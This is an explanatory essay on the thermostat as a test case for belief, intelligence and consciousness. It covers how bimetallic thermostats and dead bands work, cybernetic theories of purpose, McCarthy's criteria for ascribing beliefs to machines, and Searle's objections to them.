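# The thermostat as a test case for belief, intelligence and consciousness

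## What is a thermostat, and why is it used to test theories of mind?

A thermostat is a switch that controls heating or cooling to keep a room, an oven or a tank near a chosen temperature. Since the 1970s, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have also discussed whether it has a mind, a question seriously asked of few simpler devices. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, claimed that thermostats have beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there is something it is like to be one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, devised a measure of intelligence general enough to give even a thermostat a score. Anyone who makes the natural objection that a theory of mind is too generous if thermostats qualify needs to explain what a thermostat lacks.

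### How the device works

The classic wall thermostat works because some metals expand more than others when they warm. For each degree Celsius of warming, steel lengthens by about 11 or 12 millionths of its length and brass by 18 or 19. A strip of brass bonded to a strip of steel therefore bends as it warms. On a strip ten centimetres long, one degree of warming produces a difference in length between the two metals of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip*, a physics demonstration page, the free end of the strip moves much farther than either layer lengthens, which makes the strip useful as a temperature sensor.

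In most thermostats the strip forms a spiral. One end sits on the mechanism that the householder turns to choose a temperature, called the *set point*. The other end sits near an electrical contact that leads to the furnace. As the room cools, the strip curls until it touches the contact, which closes the circuit and starts the furnace. When the room warms up, the strip pulls away and the furnace stops. Some models also have an "anticipator", a short wire that gently heats the strip while the furnace runs, so the furnace stops a little early and the room does not overshoot the set point.

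If the strip made and broke contact at exactly the same temperature, every draught would switch the furnace on or off. Thermostats therefore have a *dead band*, a range of temperatures in which the device leaves the heating as it is. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in *What is the thermostat dead band?*, measures the band down from the set point, so a thermostat set to 70 °F with a two-degree dead band starts the heating at 68 °F. The band can also be centred on the set point, which makes the arithmetic a little simpler.

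IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, describes the most basic thermostat as a two-position on-off controller, which is the device philosophers need. A *simple thermostat* is a switch that turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another, and does nothing else, so it has no anticipator or timer.

Take a simple thermostat with a set point of 20 °C and a dead band of one degree either side. Suppose that the room cools at 0.1 °C a minute with the heating off and warms at 0.2 °C a minute with it on. (Real rooms do not change temperature at a constant rate, but nothing here turns on that.)

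| Minute | Room temperature | Heating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 °C, falling | off |
| 10 | 19 °C | switches on |
| 15 | 20 °C, rising | on |
| 20 | 21 °C | switches off |
| 30 | 20 °C, falling | off |

The room takes 20 minutes to cool from 21 °C to 19 °C with the heating off and 10 minutes to warm back up with it on, so the heating runs a third of the time.

In the table, the room is at 20 °C both at minute 0, when the heating is off, and at minute 15, when it is on. The temperature alone therefore does not determine whether the heating is on. That also depends on which edge of the dead band the room touched last, which is one bit of memory. In the snap switches that UC Santa Barbara describes, which manufacturers put in kettles and coffee makers, the shape of a bimetallic disc stores this bit. The disc flips inside out at an upper temperature and flips back at a lower one, and between the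 two it keeps the shape it took at the last flip.

Suppose the weather turns colder, so that the room loses 0.2 °C a minute and the same furnace can warm it at only 0.1 °C a minute. The heating is then off for 10 minutes and on for 20, or two-thirds of the time. It runs for more of the time because the room cools to 19 °C sooner and takes longer to get back to 21 °C. Nobody has touched the dial, and no part of the device measures the temperature outdoors.

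Engineers call this *negative feedback*, in which a measured departure from a target triggers an action that reduces it. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) explained more plainly that in negative feedback, the effects of what an object does act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. The loop runs from the room to the strip, the switch, the furnace and back to the room. If an electrician connects the switch the wrong way round, the furnace comes on above 21 °C and stays on as the room gets hotter.

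### Does a feedback loop have a purpose?

People debated whether thermostats have purposes before they debated whether thermostats have beliefs. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces the thermostat example to American psychologists and philosophers writing in 1916 and 1917, including Ralph Barton Perry in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917). According to Nahas, Perry doubted that a thermostat's adjustments amount to purpose. They restore a balance, but saying that they happen *in order to* restore it adds nothing. Perry thought purpose requires something like an animal that tries one action after another and keeps what works.

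The version of the idea that caught on came out of the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Andrew Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing an error. He, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth wrote a short paper that became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

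Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside, regardless of what the behaving object is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully by this definition. A clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, isn't directed towards a final condition. Nor does a gun, because its owner may use it for a purpose but can equally well fire it at random.

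They singled out purposeful behaviour in which signals from the goal correct the object's course as it goes along. They called it *teleological*, an old word for "directed at an end". Many scientists distrusted the word because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. On the new definition, the error at each moment controls the behaviour. This error is the gap between where the object is and where it would have to be to reach the goal, so nothing has to work backwards in time.

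The 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues doesn't mention thermostats, but its account of purpose is easy to apply to them. The goal is a room at about 20 °C, and the difference between that and the actual temperature controls the furnace. This is what the paper called non-predictive feedback, because the thermostat responds only to the current temperature. An amoeba following a chemical trail also responds only to present conditions, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be. The paper reserved purpose for objects that supply the energy of their own output, and the switch on the wall supplies none of the heat. Read strictly, then, the purpose belongs to the whole heating system, including the furnace. As Nahas notes, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (Rosenblueth and Wiener, 1950) later allowed passive objects such as a compass needle to count as purposeful.

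Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that second paper in reply to Taylor, who had criticised the first on many points. One of his examples was a pendulum, which returns to its lowest point in smaller and smaller swings after a gust of wind knocks it aside. If returning to the same condition after a disturbance is enough for having a goal, then a pendulum and a marble in a bowl both have goals.

Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, gives the usual answer, which is to examine the mechanism as well as the behaviour. The philosopher Ernest Nagel required the relevant parts of a goal-directed system to be independent of one another except for the way someone has connected them. If the wire between a thermostat and its furnace is cut, the strip can be in any position whether the furnace is on or off. In a pendulum, the laws of motion fix the displacement and the restoring force together, so they cannot be disconnected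 in this way. This requirement separates the two cases, but it gives up part of the aim of the 1943 paper, because an observer can no longer establish a purpose from outward behaviour alone. The other answer, to which Tugby is rather sympathetic, is that goal-directedness comes in degrees and the marble has it to a very small degree.

Tugby is more concerned about goals that the system never reaches. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C, but someone leaves a window open in January, and the furnace runs all day without getting the room above 15 °C. What makes 20 °C the goal, when the room has settled at 15? One reply is that the room *would* reach 20 °C if somebody shut the window, but one must then explain why that is true without appealing to goals again. Some later defenders of the feedback account replied instead that the position of the dial represents the target inside the device. This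 reply turns an argument about control engineering into one about the mind, and Tugby finds it hard to accept because a thermostat has nothing resembling a mind and so can hardly represent anything to itself.

### Belief, intelligence and consciousness

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. *Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather. Despite the name, it has no special connection with intending to do things. A state can be about something that does not exist, as when chemists search for an element that turns out not to be there. Many philosophers have treated intentionality as what distinguishes the mental from everything else. A *belief* is a state of taking something to be so, for instance that the room is cold. It can be true or false, and it guides what the believer does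 in combination with what the believer wants. *Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. Feeling cold is an example, while a low reading on a thermometer presumably is not.

Intelligence is harder to define, and much of the dispute over it is about the definition. Roughly, it is the ability to achieve goals, and a more intelligent system can achieve them in a wider range of circumstances.

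People have asked whether a thermostat has beliefs, whether it is intelligent and whether it is conscious. These questions are easy to confuse because the answer to all three is yes for a healthy adult human. In other cases, the answers can differ.

Whether a system has beliefs and how well it scores on a measure of intelligence can vary independently. If a thermostat is wired backwards, its strip still bends with the temperature. Anyone who counts the bend as a belief about the temperature because the two vary together must credit the miswired thermostat with the same belief. But any measure of intelligence that rewards keeping the room near 20 °C will give it a very low score. Systems that differ in whether they have beliefs can also get the same score. Such a measure depends on what a system observes, what it does and how well things turn out, so two systems that always behave alike score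 the same, even if one has beliefs and the other is a fixed table of responses.

Consciousness is distinct from both belief and intelligence. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France but presumably feels nothing. A newborn baby in pain feels a great deal but may have no beliefs about it. Chess programs beat the best human players, but hardly anyone takes this as evidence that the programs are conscious.

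Belief, intelligence and consciousness may still be connected. If only a conscious being can really believe anything, then a thermostat without experience has no beliefs. But that is a substantial claim about belief and needs its own argument, which showing that thermostats feel nothing does not provide.

### Why use such a simple case?

When people disagree about whether a crab or a large neural network believes anything, they can always attribute their disagreement to what nobody yet knows about its insides. A simple thermostat leaves no such unknowns, since it has only a strip, a contact, a wire, and one bit of memory. Two philosophers can agree on every line of the table above and still disagree about whether, at minute 10, the device believed that the room was too cold. No further measurement would help them, so their disagreement has to be about what a belief is.

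The example also forces sceptics to say what the thermostat lacks. Perhaps it has too few states, or cannot learn, or has no use for its "belief" beyond working one switch. One can test each proposal by imagining a thermostat with the missing feature added and by checking whether mice and chess programs have that feature.

One weakness of the method is that it relies heavily on a feeling that the answer is obviously no. Tugby is wary of the pendulum for a similar reason, because such counterexamples rest on intuitions about what falls under a concept, and it is hard to draw firm conclusions from those. A theorist can accept the odd result and say that the thermostat has a few very simple beliefs. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the theorist means by "belief", and on whether the word helps to explain or predict anything that a description of the strip and the switch does not.

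## What did McCarthy mean by saying that thermostats have beliefs?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) proposed rules for deciding when it is right to say a machine believes something, and the thermostat was his first example. He wanted the rules for a practical reason. A program that plans trips has to work out what travel agents and airline reservation computers know, so someone has to define knowing and believing precisely enough for a program to use.

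McCarthy chose to ascribe mental qualities to machines one at a time rather than ask whether machines have minds. He said he would not try to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". McCarthy (1983) explained why in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a draft of a popular article. If the definition of a mind includes most of what a human mind has, then no present machine has one, and the discussion ends before anyone can use ordinary psychology to understand machines.

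### Legitimate ascriptions and useful ones

McCarthy considered it *legitimate* to say that a machine believes something if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it *useful* if it helps someone understand how the machine is built, what it has done or will do, or how to repair or improve it. A statement can be legitimate without being useful. Beliefs are easiest to ascribe to machines whose workings are known, such as thermostats, but ascribing them is most useful when the workings are largely unknown.

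One might expect the usefulness to disappear once somebody has the complete listing of a program, because simulating the program step by step will show what it does without any concept of belief. McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs even then:

1. The program's state at a given moment is usually hidden, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what an observer can find out about it.
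2. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or nobody may know enough about the program's surroundings to set one up. Predicting what a program with certain beliefs will do may not take a computer at all.
3. Beliefs may support general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.
4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
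5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. A programmer can often diagnose a false belief first and only then look for the code that caused it.
6. The difference between this program and another, real or imagined, may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

His example of a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users, illustrates several of these. A user complains that the system won't run his job. Perhaps it believes that he doesn't want to run, that he has just run, that he has used up his quota, or that his job needs something unavailable. Someone who knows very little about the code can often test these guesses.

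McCarthy pointed out that all six reasons come from limits on what people can find out and work out. Those limits hardly matter for a simple thermostat, because its owner can take off the cover and look at the strip, and can predict its behavior over the next half-hour with a few lines of arithmetic. Only the sixth reason matters much for thermostats, because ones with quite different insides can share the same three beliefs.

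### Concepts that belong to a rough theory

McCarthy thought that attempts to define mental terms had gone wrong largely because people had used too few kinds of definition. He added two. One is *definition relative to an approximate theory*. Suppose that a detailed theory T describes the world by a state s, and a rougher theory T′ describes it by a state s′. The rough theory need not apply everywhere, but wherever it does, some rough state corresponds to the detailed one:

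∀s (atp(s, T′) ⊃ ∃s′ corr(s, s′))

Here atp(s, T′) means that T′ is applicable when the world is in state s, and corr(s, s′) means that s′ corresponds to s. Some quantities in the rough theory match quantities in the detailed one, but others may not, and a concept defined in terms of those others has a meaning only within the rough theory. In a letter to colleagues, McCarthy (1977) stressed that nobody has to assume the rough theory is true. A definition that relies on it can be useful even if the concept has no definition in any more refined theory.

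He illustrated this with two ski instructors. One says that a pupil would not have fallen if he had bent his knees. The other says that he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. According to McCarthy, they can settle the disagreement because they share a theory of skiing. That theory treats bending the knees and placing the weight as separate, so the instructors can imagine changing one without changing the other. In reality the two may not be separate, since a skier who bends his knees may also shift his weight.

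McCarthy wanted this kind of definition mainly for concepts such as deliberate action. He called a machine's output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. A similar sentence about a thermostat would be "It would not have turned the heating on if it had believed that the room was OK". This is plainly true in a rough theory that treats the belief and the goal as separate items. But if the thermostat is described only as brass and steel, it is unclear what change we are supposed to imagine. One could change the supposed belief by warming the room, pushing the strip with a finger or turning the dial, and these would have different effects.

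### Judging a whole set of beliefs

McCarthy relied mainly on his other new kind of definition, the *structural* definition, to define belief. A structural definition refers to the state inside a system, whereas a behavioural definition refers to what the system does or would do. He distrusted behavioural definitions because one mental quality can prevent another from showing. For example, a person may think a colleague stupid but be too polite to say so.

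If we know a machine's structure, we can define a *belief predicate* B(s, p), a rule that determines whether the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. Whoever ascribes the beliefs chooses the language of the sentences for convenience. Nothing in the machine has to resemble the sentences, so we can discuss the beliefs of dogs and thermostats without supposing that they know English.

A rule of this kind fits only one machine, and McCarthy thought it impossible to write a single rule for all machines in all surroundings. He therefore proposed a *second-order structural definition*, a predicate β(W, M, B) that is true when B is a good belief predicate for machine M in world W. It is second-order because it applies to B, which is itself a predicate that applies to states and sentences.

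"Good" here means that the beliefs agree with people's ideas of what the machine would believe, not that they are true. This definition would be circular on its own, but McCarthy also listed seven criteria for judging a belief predicate.

### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy considered a simple thermostat with a dead band of one degree on either side of the set point. He allowed it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He assigned the beliefs to states of the device "in the obvious way". With a set point of 20 °C, this presumably means that the thermostat believes the room is too cold below 19 °C, too hot above 21 °C and OK in between.

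| Room temperature | Belief | Signal to the furnace | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C or below | "The room is too cold" | start | on |
| Between 19 °C and 21 °C, last at 19 °C | "The room is OK" | none | on |
| Between 19 °C and 21 °C, last at 21 °C | "The room is OK" | none | off |
| 21 °C or above | "The room is too hot" | stop | off |

Inside the dead band, the thermostat has the same belief and goal whether the heating is on or off, so someone who knew only its beliefs could not work out whether the furnace was running. McCarthy accepted this, since he wrote that the device has no opinion about whether the heat is on. In his description, the beliefs explain the messages that the thermostat sends. If the furnace keeps following the last message it received, the beliefs explain everything the thermostat does. A thermostat with a snap disc, however, stores the last message itself, so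 it has an internal state that affects the heating but corresponds to none of the three beliefs.

McCarthy briefly compared this predicate with his criteria. He found that the thermostat's beliefs are consistent, arise from observation and lead to action that fits its goal, and that it does no reasoning. Checking the criteria one at a time gives a less clear-cut result. The criteria are numbered as in McCarthy's Stanford memo.

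| Criterion | What McCarthy looked for | Simple thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | The beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of them. | Idle: none of the three sentences follows from another. |
| 2.2 | Beliefs change reasonably and not too fast. New ones follow from old ones or arrive as messages or observations. | Met: they change with the observed temperature. |
| 2.3 | The beliefs are as consistent as possible. | Met: it has only one belief about the room at a time. |
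| 2.4 | Some beliefs express goals, and the machine does what it believes will achieve them. | Met, if read loosely. |
| 2.5 | If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has a goal that involves lying. | Idle: it sends only commands. |
| 2.6 | Some machines have beliefs about their own beliefs and knowledge. | Idle: it has none. |
| 2.7 | The predicate ascribes few beliefs, which change little, and preferably fits a family of machines. | Failed by one belief, though it does fit a family. |

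McCarthy was right that the thermostat's beliefs are consistent, but he gave an odd reason. He wrote that they are independent of one another, yet a room that is too cold cannot also be too hot. The thermostat avoids contradiction because it never holds two of these beliefs at once.

Under 2.4, a machine does what it *believes* will achieve its goal, so it needs some belief about what its actions achieve. But McCarthy's thermostat has no belief about what a furnace does. The person who ascribes the beliefs knows that furnaces warm rooms and supplies the missing step. McCarthy in effect settled for the weaker condition that the action should accord with the goal.

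In the exact part of criterion 2.7, McCarthy preferred one belief predicate to another if it ascribes only some of the beliefs that the other does and accounts for the same state changes and outputs. By this rule, the thermostat's predicate is better without "The room is OK". The thermostat then believes that the room is too cold at 19 °C or below and too hot at 21 °C or above, and believes nothing in between. These beliefs still account for every signal it sends. "The room is too hot" cannot also be removed, because the predicate would then no longer distinguish the states in which the thermostat stops the furnace from those in which it does nothing.

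He could easily have accepted that correction. More importantly, 2.7 compares belief predicates only with one another. A description of the strip and the switch accounts for all the same signals without any beliefs, and the criterion does not compare the two kinds of description. The criteria help to decide which beliefs a thermostat has, if it has any. The case for ascribing any at all has to rest on McCarthy's separate claims about when doing so is legitimate and when it is useful.

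### Can two sets of beliefs both be right?

McCarthy offered a second belief predicate, under which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He thought it unclear which predicate was better, but he would use the second to allow for errors in the thermometer.

The choice of predicate matters when diagnosing a faulty thermostat. Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C and the room is at 20 °C, but the strip responds as if the room were at 17 °C, so the furnace runs until the room reaches 24 °C. Under the three-sentence predicate, the thermostat falsely believes that the room is too cold, which could be the fault of either the strip or the dial. Under the other predicate, it believes that the room is at 17 °C and should be at 20 °C, so a repairer knows to check the strip.

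But one of these beliefs changes every time the strip moves, which counts against the predicate under criterion 2.7. The same fact counts in its favour under criterion 2.4, because McCarthy wanted to treat changes of internal state as changes of belief where that was reasonable. He gave the criteria no weights, so they don't settle which of the two predicates is better.

This matters because McCarthy also needed a way to get from whole predicates to single beliefs. His rule was that a machine believes p in state s if *every* reasonably good predicate ascribes p to it in that state. The two thermostat predicates have no sentence in common, so on a literal reading the thermostat would believe nothing. Criterion 2.1 can fix this, because "The room is too cold" is an obvious enough consequence of "It is 17 °C" and "It should be 20 °C". Adding such consequences to the second predicate makes the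 two agree.

In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1986) argued that there are rarely real rivals to a sensible interpretation of a system's beliefs. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. The solver does not prove that a solution is the only one, but a second sensible solution hardly ever exists if the key is much shorter than the message. Similarly, he thought, there would be only one way to interpret a reasonably elaborate robot in terms of beliefs and goals. Rival interpretations arise from some symmetry in the problem, and other cases leave only a minor detail open.

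The argument is plausible for elaborate robots, but McCarthy made an exception in the 1979 paper for very short cryptograms, and a thermostat is comparable to one of those. He did not consider a predicate on which the thermostat believes "The room is too cold" for as long as the heating is on, and otherwise believes nothing. This predicate needs one sentence instead of three. The beliefs change twice in each heating cycle instead of four times, and they still show whether the furnace is running. But when the room has warmed to 20 °C with the furnace still on, the thermostat believes on this predicate that the room is too cold, and on McCarthy's that it is OK. If both predicates are reasonably good, then by his rule for single beliefs the thermostat believes only that the room is too cold when the temperature is 19 °C or below, and believes nothing when it is higher.

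### A stuck valve and a cut wire

McCarthy also gave an example from his own house, where thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water and a third kept the water at the right temperature. One day it was too hot upstairs. He reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly *believed* it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly *believed* the water was too cold. Both guesses were wrong. The downstairs controller had *tried* to turn off the flow but *couldn't*, because a valve was stuck.

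This vocabulary distinguishes a false belief from a failed attempt, which call for different repairs, but asking whether a sensor or a valve is at fault makes the same distinction. The vocabulary was more useful to McCarthy for describing what the system lacked. It did not know that its attempt had failed, so it could not report the failure or adapt to it. The household adapted by turning everything off until the house cooled and then letting both floors warm up together, which the equipment was physically capable of doing itself. Because plumbers were getting more expensive and microcomputers cheaper, McCarthy wanted a system that would know more about the house and its own state of health, and the language of belief let him specify it briefly.

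McCarthy then asked whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He wanted to say yes, because ascribing this knowledge might help someone repair it. A behavioural definition would have trouble doing so, since nothing the thermostat "knows" now affects the heating. McCarthy justified his answer by distinguishing a broken temperature control system from a collection of parts. Both descriptions fit the object, but only the first gives a reason to ascribe to it the beliefs that working thermostats have. Whether the object has beliefs therefore depends partly on how an observer classifies it, which will be hard to accept for people who think that an object either has a belief or doesn't, regardless of how anyone describes it.

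### Stones and cars

A theory that ascribes beliefs to thermostats needs some way to avoid ascribing them to everything. McCarthy used criterion 2.7 to deny them to stones. A stone doesn't do anything, so ascribing no beliefs to it accounts for its behaviour as well as ascribing any would.

A marble in a bowl is harder to exclude, because it does move. Someone could say it believes it is off-centre and wants to be at the bottom, and ascribing no beliefs to it would not explain the movement in the same way. McCarthy's best defence is probably 2.2, under which new beliefs should come from old ones or arrive on input lines as messages or observations. A marble has no input separate from its own motion. This defence is close to Nagel's requirement of independent parts, which excluded the pendulum.

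For McCarthy, a more complex machine isn't necessarily a better candidate for having beliefs. In a note to the 1979 paper, he observed that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. He thought the same might be true of a computer's basic hardware without its program. He didn't explain why, but his criteria suggest that an ordinary car is a poor candidate because it goes where the driver steers it, and no goal of its own helps to explain where it ends up. A car with cruise control, which adjusts the engine to hold a chosen speed, would be about as good a candidate as the thermostat. This rules out the objection that a thermostat is just too simple to believe anything.

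### How seriously did he mean it?

McCarthy conceded that ascribing beliefs to simple thermostats is unnecessary for studying them and has only modest intellectual benefit. He wrote that he defended it partly to provoke people who thought all talk of machine beliefs was sloppy. In his similarly combative working notes of December 1975, McCarthy (1975) wrote that he was plunging ahead with ascribing mental qualities and might have to take some back, but would listen only to criticism of particular definitions, not to general advice to be more cautious.

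The claim was partly a tease, but McCarthy also had a serious reason for making it. In the 1983 draft that explained his piecemeal approach, he wrote that he had chosen the thermostat precisely because people can understand it without the concept of belief. If thermostats were the only things to think about, nobody would bother with the concept, just as nobody would bother with numbers if every set had exactly one member. But a theory of number has to include one, and it works best if it includes zero too. McCarthy suggested that in a theory of mental qualities, the thermostat is like the number one and a stone is like zero.

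The comparison is a fair defence against the charge of silliness, but it assumes part of what is in dispute. Everyone agrees that one and a million are both numbers, whereas McCarthy's critics deny that a thermostat has even a small amount of what people have.

A later draft of the article discusses the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that if the owner put the control on a radiator, the control would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy argued that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks, and that the wording probably helped some users. This example makes a slightly stronger case for the usefulness of ascribing beliefs than the one in the 1979 paper, because a person who has never heard of a bimetallic strip can learn from one sentence where not to put the control.

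To show more substantial benefits of using mental terms, McCarthy had to imagine a fancier device. His main idea for the article, as given in *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (McCarthy, 1983), was to elaborate the thermostat until it is hard to describe what is known about it without mental terms. The finished draft describes a climate controller that knows what temperature each member of a family prefers, detects who is in the room and works out a compromise. Someone in an uncomfortable room might suppose that it has forgotten what he likes, has confused him with Grandpa, or is keeping the room hot in case Grandpa comes in. A child who could not read the manual could still ask an adult to tell the controller that Grandpa isn't there. A request phrased in terms of circuits would have to be longer to do the same job.

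The fancy controller shows that talk of beliefs can be useful, but not that ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat is legitimate. That depends on whether "It believes that the room is too cold" expresses the same information about the thermostat as it does about a person. McCarthy himself listed much that the sentence does not express about a thermostat. The thermostat has no beliefs about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, and it does not believe that it is a thermostat or that it believes anything. McCarthy added that we need not say it understands the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of the sentence belongs to "our language, not its".

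A person who believes that the room is too cold can also think that the soup is too cold, wonder who left the window open, and put on a jumper instead of lighting the fire. A thermostat can do none of this, but it shares with the person a state that registers the cold and, given a goal, leads to action against it. Saying that the thermostat believes the room is too cold is legitimate if it means only that the thermostat has such a state, but not if it also implies the person's other abilities. McCarthy's definition does not settle how much the ascription implies.

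In his letter of February 1977, McCarthy admitted that he had not yet formulated why he used mental terms instead of speaking of "pseudo-beliefs" or the presence of information. The test of legitimacy in the 1979 paper amounts to an answer, but only for readers who accept that what a thermostat shares with a person is enough to justify those terms. The philosopher John Searle, who attacked the thermostat claim in 1980, did not accept this.

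## Does Searle's objection defeat McCarthy's claim?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough to make a computer understand anything. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he produces answers that look like a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a question-answering program, but he understands no Chinese. He concluded that the computer does not understand it either.

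This argument, now called the Chinese room, has little direct bearing on thermostats, because it is about programs and a strip with a switch does not run one in any ordinary sense. Searle brought up thermostats in a digression, where he quoted McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". He wrote that he did not aim to argue against McCarthy, and would simply assert that humans have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. Despite that disclaimer, the digression contains an argument, which draws on an earlier passage about tools:

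1. People say that an automatic door knows when to open, or that a thermostat perceives changes in the temperature. They find this natural because tools are extensions of their own purposes. Such statements are metaphors and prove nothing about doors or thermostats.
2. A science of the mind must be able to separate mental systems from nonmental ones.
3. The difference must be intrinsic to the systems. Otherwise, anyone who liked could treat people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental.
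4. According to McCarthy, "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that people do, and so do most of the other machines in the room.
5. If he is right, the mind is everywhere, and his theory cannot tell us what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

Searle was right that ordinary speech doesn't show whether thermostats have beliefs. But explaining why people talk this way does not show that what they say is false. They find it equally natural to say that a dog wants its dinner, and Searle took that literally. His explanation also applies only to tools, yet people say that a wild plant wants more light.

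It is reasonable to require a science of the mind to distinguish minds from other things, but McCarthy's theory does not obviously fail to do so. He denied that stones have beliefs and thought it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars. Unlike Searle, he ascribed them to thermostats. To show that McCarthy was wrong, Searle needed a reason for excluding thermostats, but in the digression he mostly asserted that they have no beliefs, which is what McCarthy disputed.

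McCarthy has more trouble with the requirement that the difference be intrinsic. On his account, how an observer classifies a thermostat with its wires cut partly determines whether it still knows that the room is too cold, so the knowledge is not intrinsic to the thermostat.

Searle also argued, more briefly, that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He took John Marshall, in a commentary printed with the article, to mean that science might overturn this supposed fact just as it overturned the belief that tables are solid. Searle replied that physicists had discovered something new about the inside of tables, whereas everybody already knows the relevant facts about thermostats. This distinction is fair but doesn't help him much, because people who agree on all those facts can still disagree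 about what a belief is. Searle can't settle that disagreement by treating his own answer as one of the facts.

### Checking a thermostat against Searle's list

Searle asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for the metal on the wall to have real beliefs. He listed features that real beliefs have or can have, and declared that the thermostat "is not a candidate". He did not check the features one at a time, so the table gives a result for each, using its usual meaning.

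| Feature | Usual meaning | Simple thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of fit | A belief is supposed to match the world. A desire is for the world to match it. | Arguably has both kinds. |
| Propositional content | The believer takes something in particular to be so, such as that it is raining. | Disputed: an observer chooses the sentence. |
| Conditions of satisfaction | Something would have to be the case for the belief to be true. | Disputed: they are easy to state ("the room is at 19 °C or below"), but an observer states them. |
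| Strong or weak | The believer can be more or less confident. | Lacks it. |
| Nervous, anxious or secure | The believer can have feelings about the belief. | Lacks it, unless thermostats have feelings. |
| Dogmatic, rational or superstitious | The believer can handle evidence well or badly. | Lacks it: it has only one way to respond to a temperature. |
| Blind faith or hesitant cogitation | The believer can think a matter over, or fail to. | Lacks it. |

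Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. If someone believes there is milk in the fridge and there is none, the belief is mistaken. If someone wants milk in the fridge and there is none, what needs to change is the contents of the fridge. A thermostat has something like both directions of fit. When the room cools, the strip changes to match the room. When the room is colder than the dial setting, the furnace warms the room and the setting stays the same. Searle could reply that nothing in a thermostat is *supposed* to match anything, except from the point of view of the people who made it and use it.

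A thermostat cannot be anxious, dogmatic or hesitant, but it is doubtful that every believer must be capable of all this. Searle accepted that dogs have mental states. A dog that thinks its owner is at the door may be excited about it, but it is hard to imagine the dog holding this belief as a blind faith. Varying confidence, on the other hand, is easy to build into a machine. A spam filter that gives one message a 99% chance of being junk and another a 60% chance has something like a strong belief and a weak one, but this would hardly have persuaded Searle that it has a mind. The items on his list that matter most to whether a state is a belief are direction of fit, propositional content and conditions of satisfaction, and these are the ones a thermostat comes closest to having.

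Searle gave a better reason for excluding thermostats when he discussed robots. He wrote that people ascribe minds to apes, monkeys and dogs because they cannot otherwise make sense of the animals' behaviour and can see that the animals are made of similar stuff to themselves. Neither reason applies to a thermostat, because its strip and switch explain everything it does and it is made of brass and steel. Searle thought people would stop ascribing a mind to a robot if they could explain its behaviour without one, and McCarthy had already admitted that nobody needs the concept of belief to understand a thermostat.

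This is probably the strongest objection to thermostat beliefs in the article, but it would also count against a dog's beliefs if physiologists could one day explain everything the dog does in terms of its nerve cells. Such an explanation would not show that the dog believes nothing. Searle thought that mental states occur in the brain and that brain processes cause them, so he could not treat a complete physical explanation as proof that there is no mind, and would have to rely on what thermostats are made of.

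### The candle and the number one

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, a draft dated 16 April, McCarthy (1980) attributed Searle's dismissal to a misunderstanding. He denied holding the "pantheistic" view that all machinery, including telephones, light switches and calculators, has beliefs. The journal published his commentary as *Beliefs, Machines, and Theories*.

Searle made McCarthy's claim broader than it was. The sentence he quoted was about "most machines capable of problem solving performance", but he applied it to most of the machines in the room, including the light switch, which does not solve problems. In a later book, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle restored the qualification about problem-solving but changed "most" to "almost any". He also recalled that when he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, McCarthy gave much the same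 three as in his paper.

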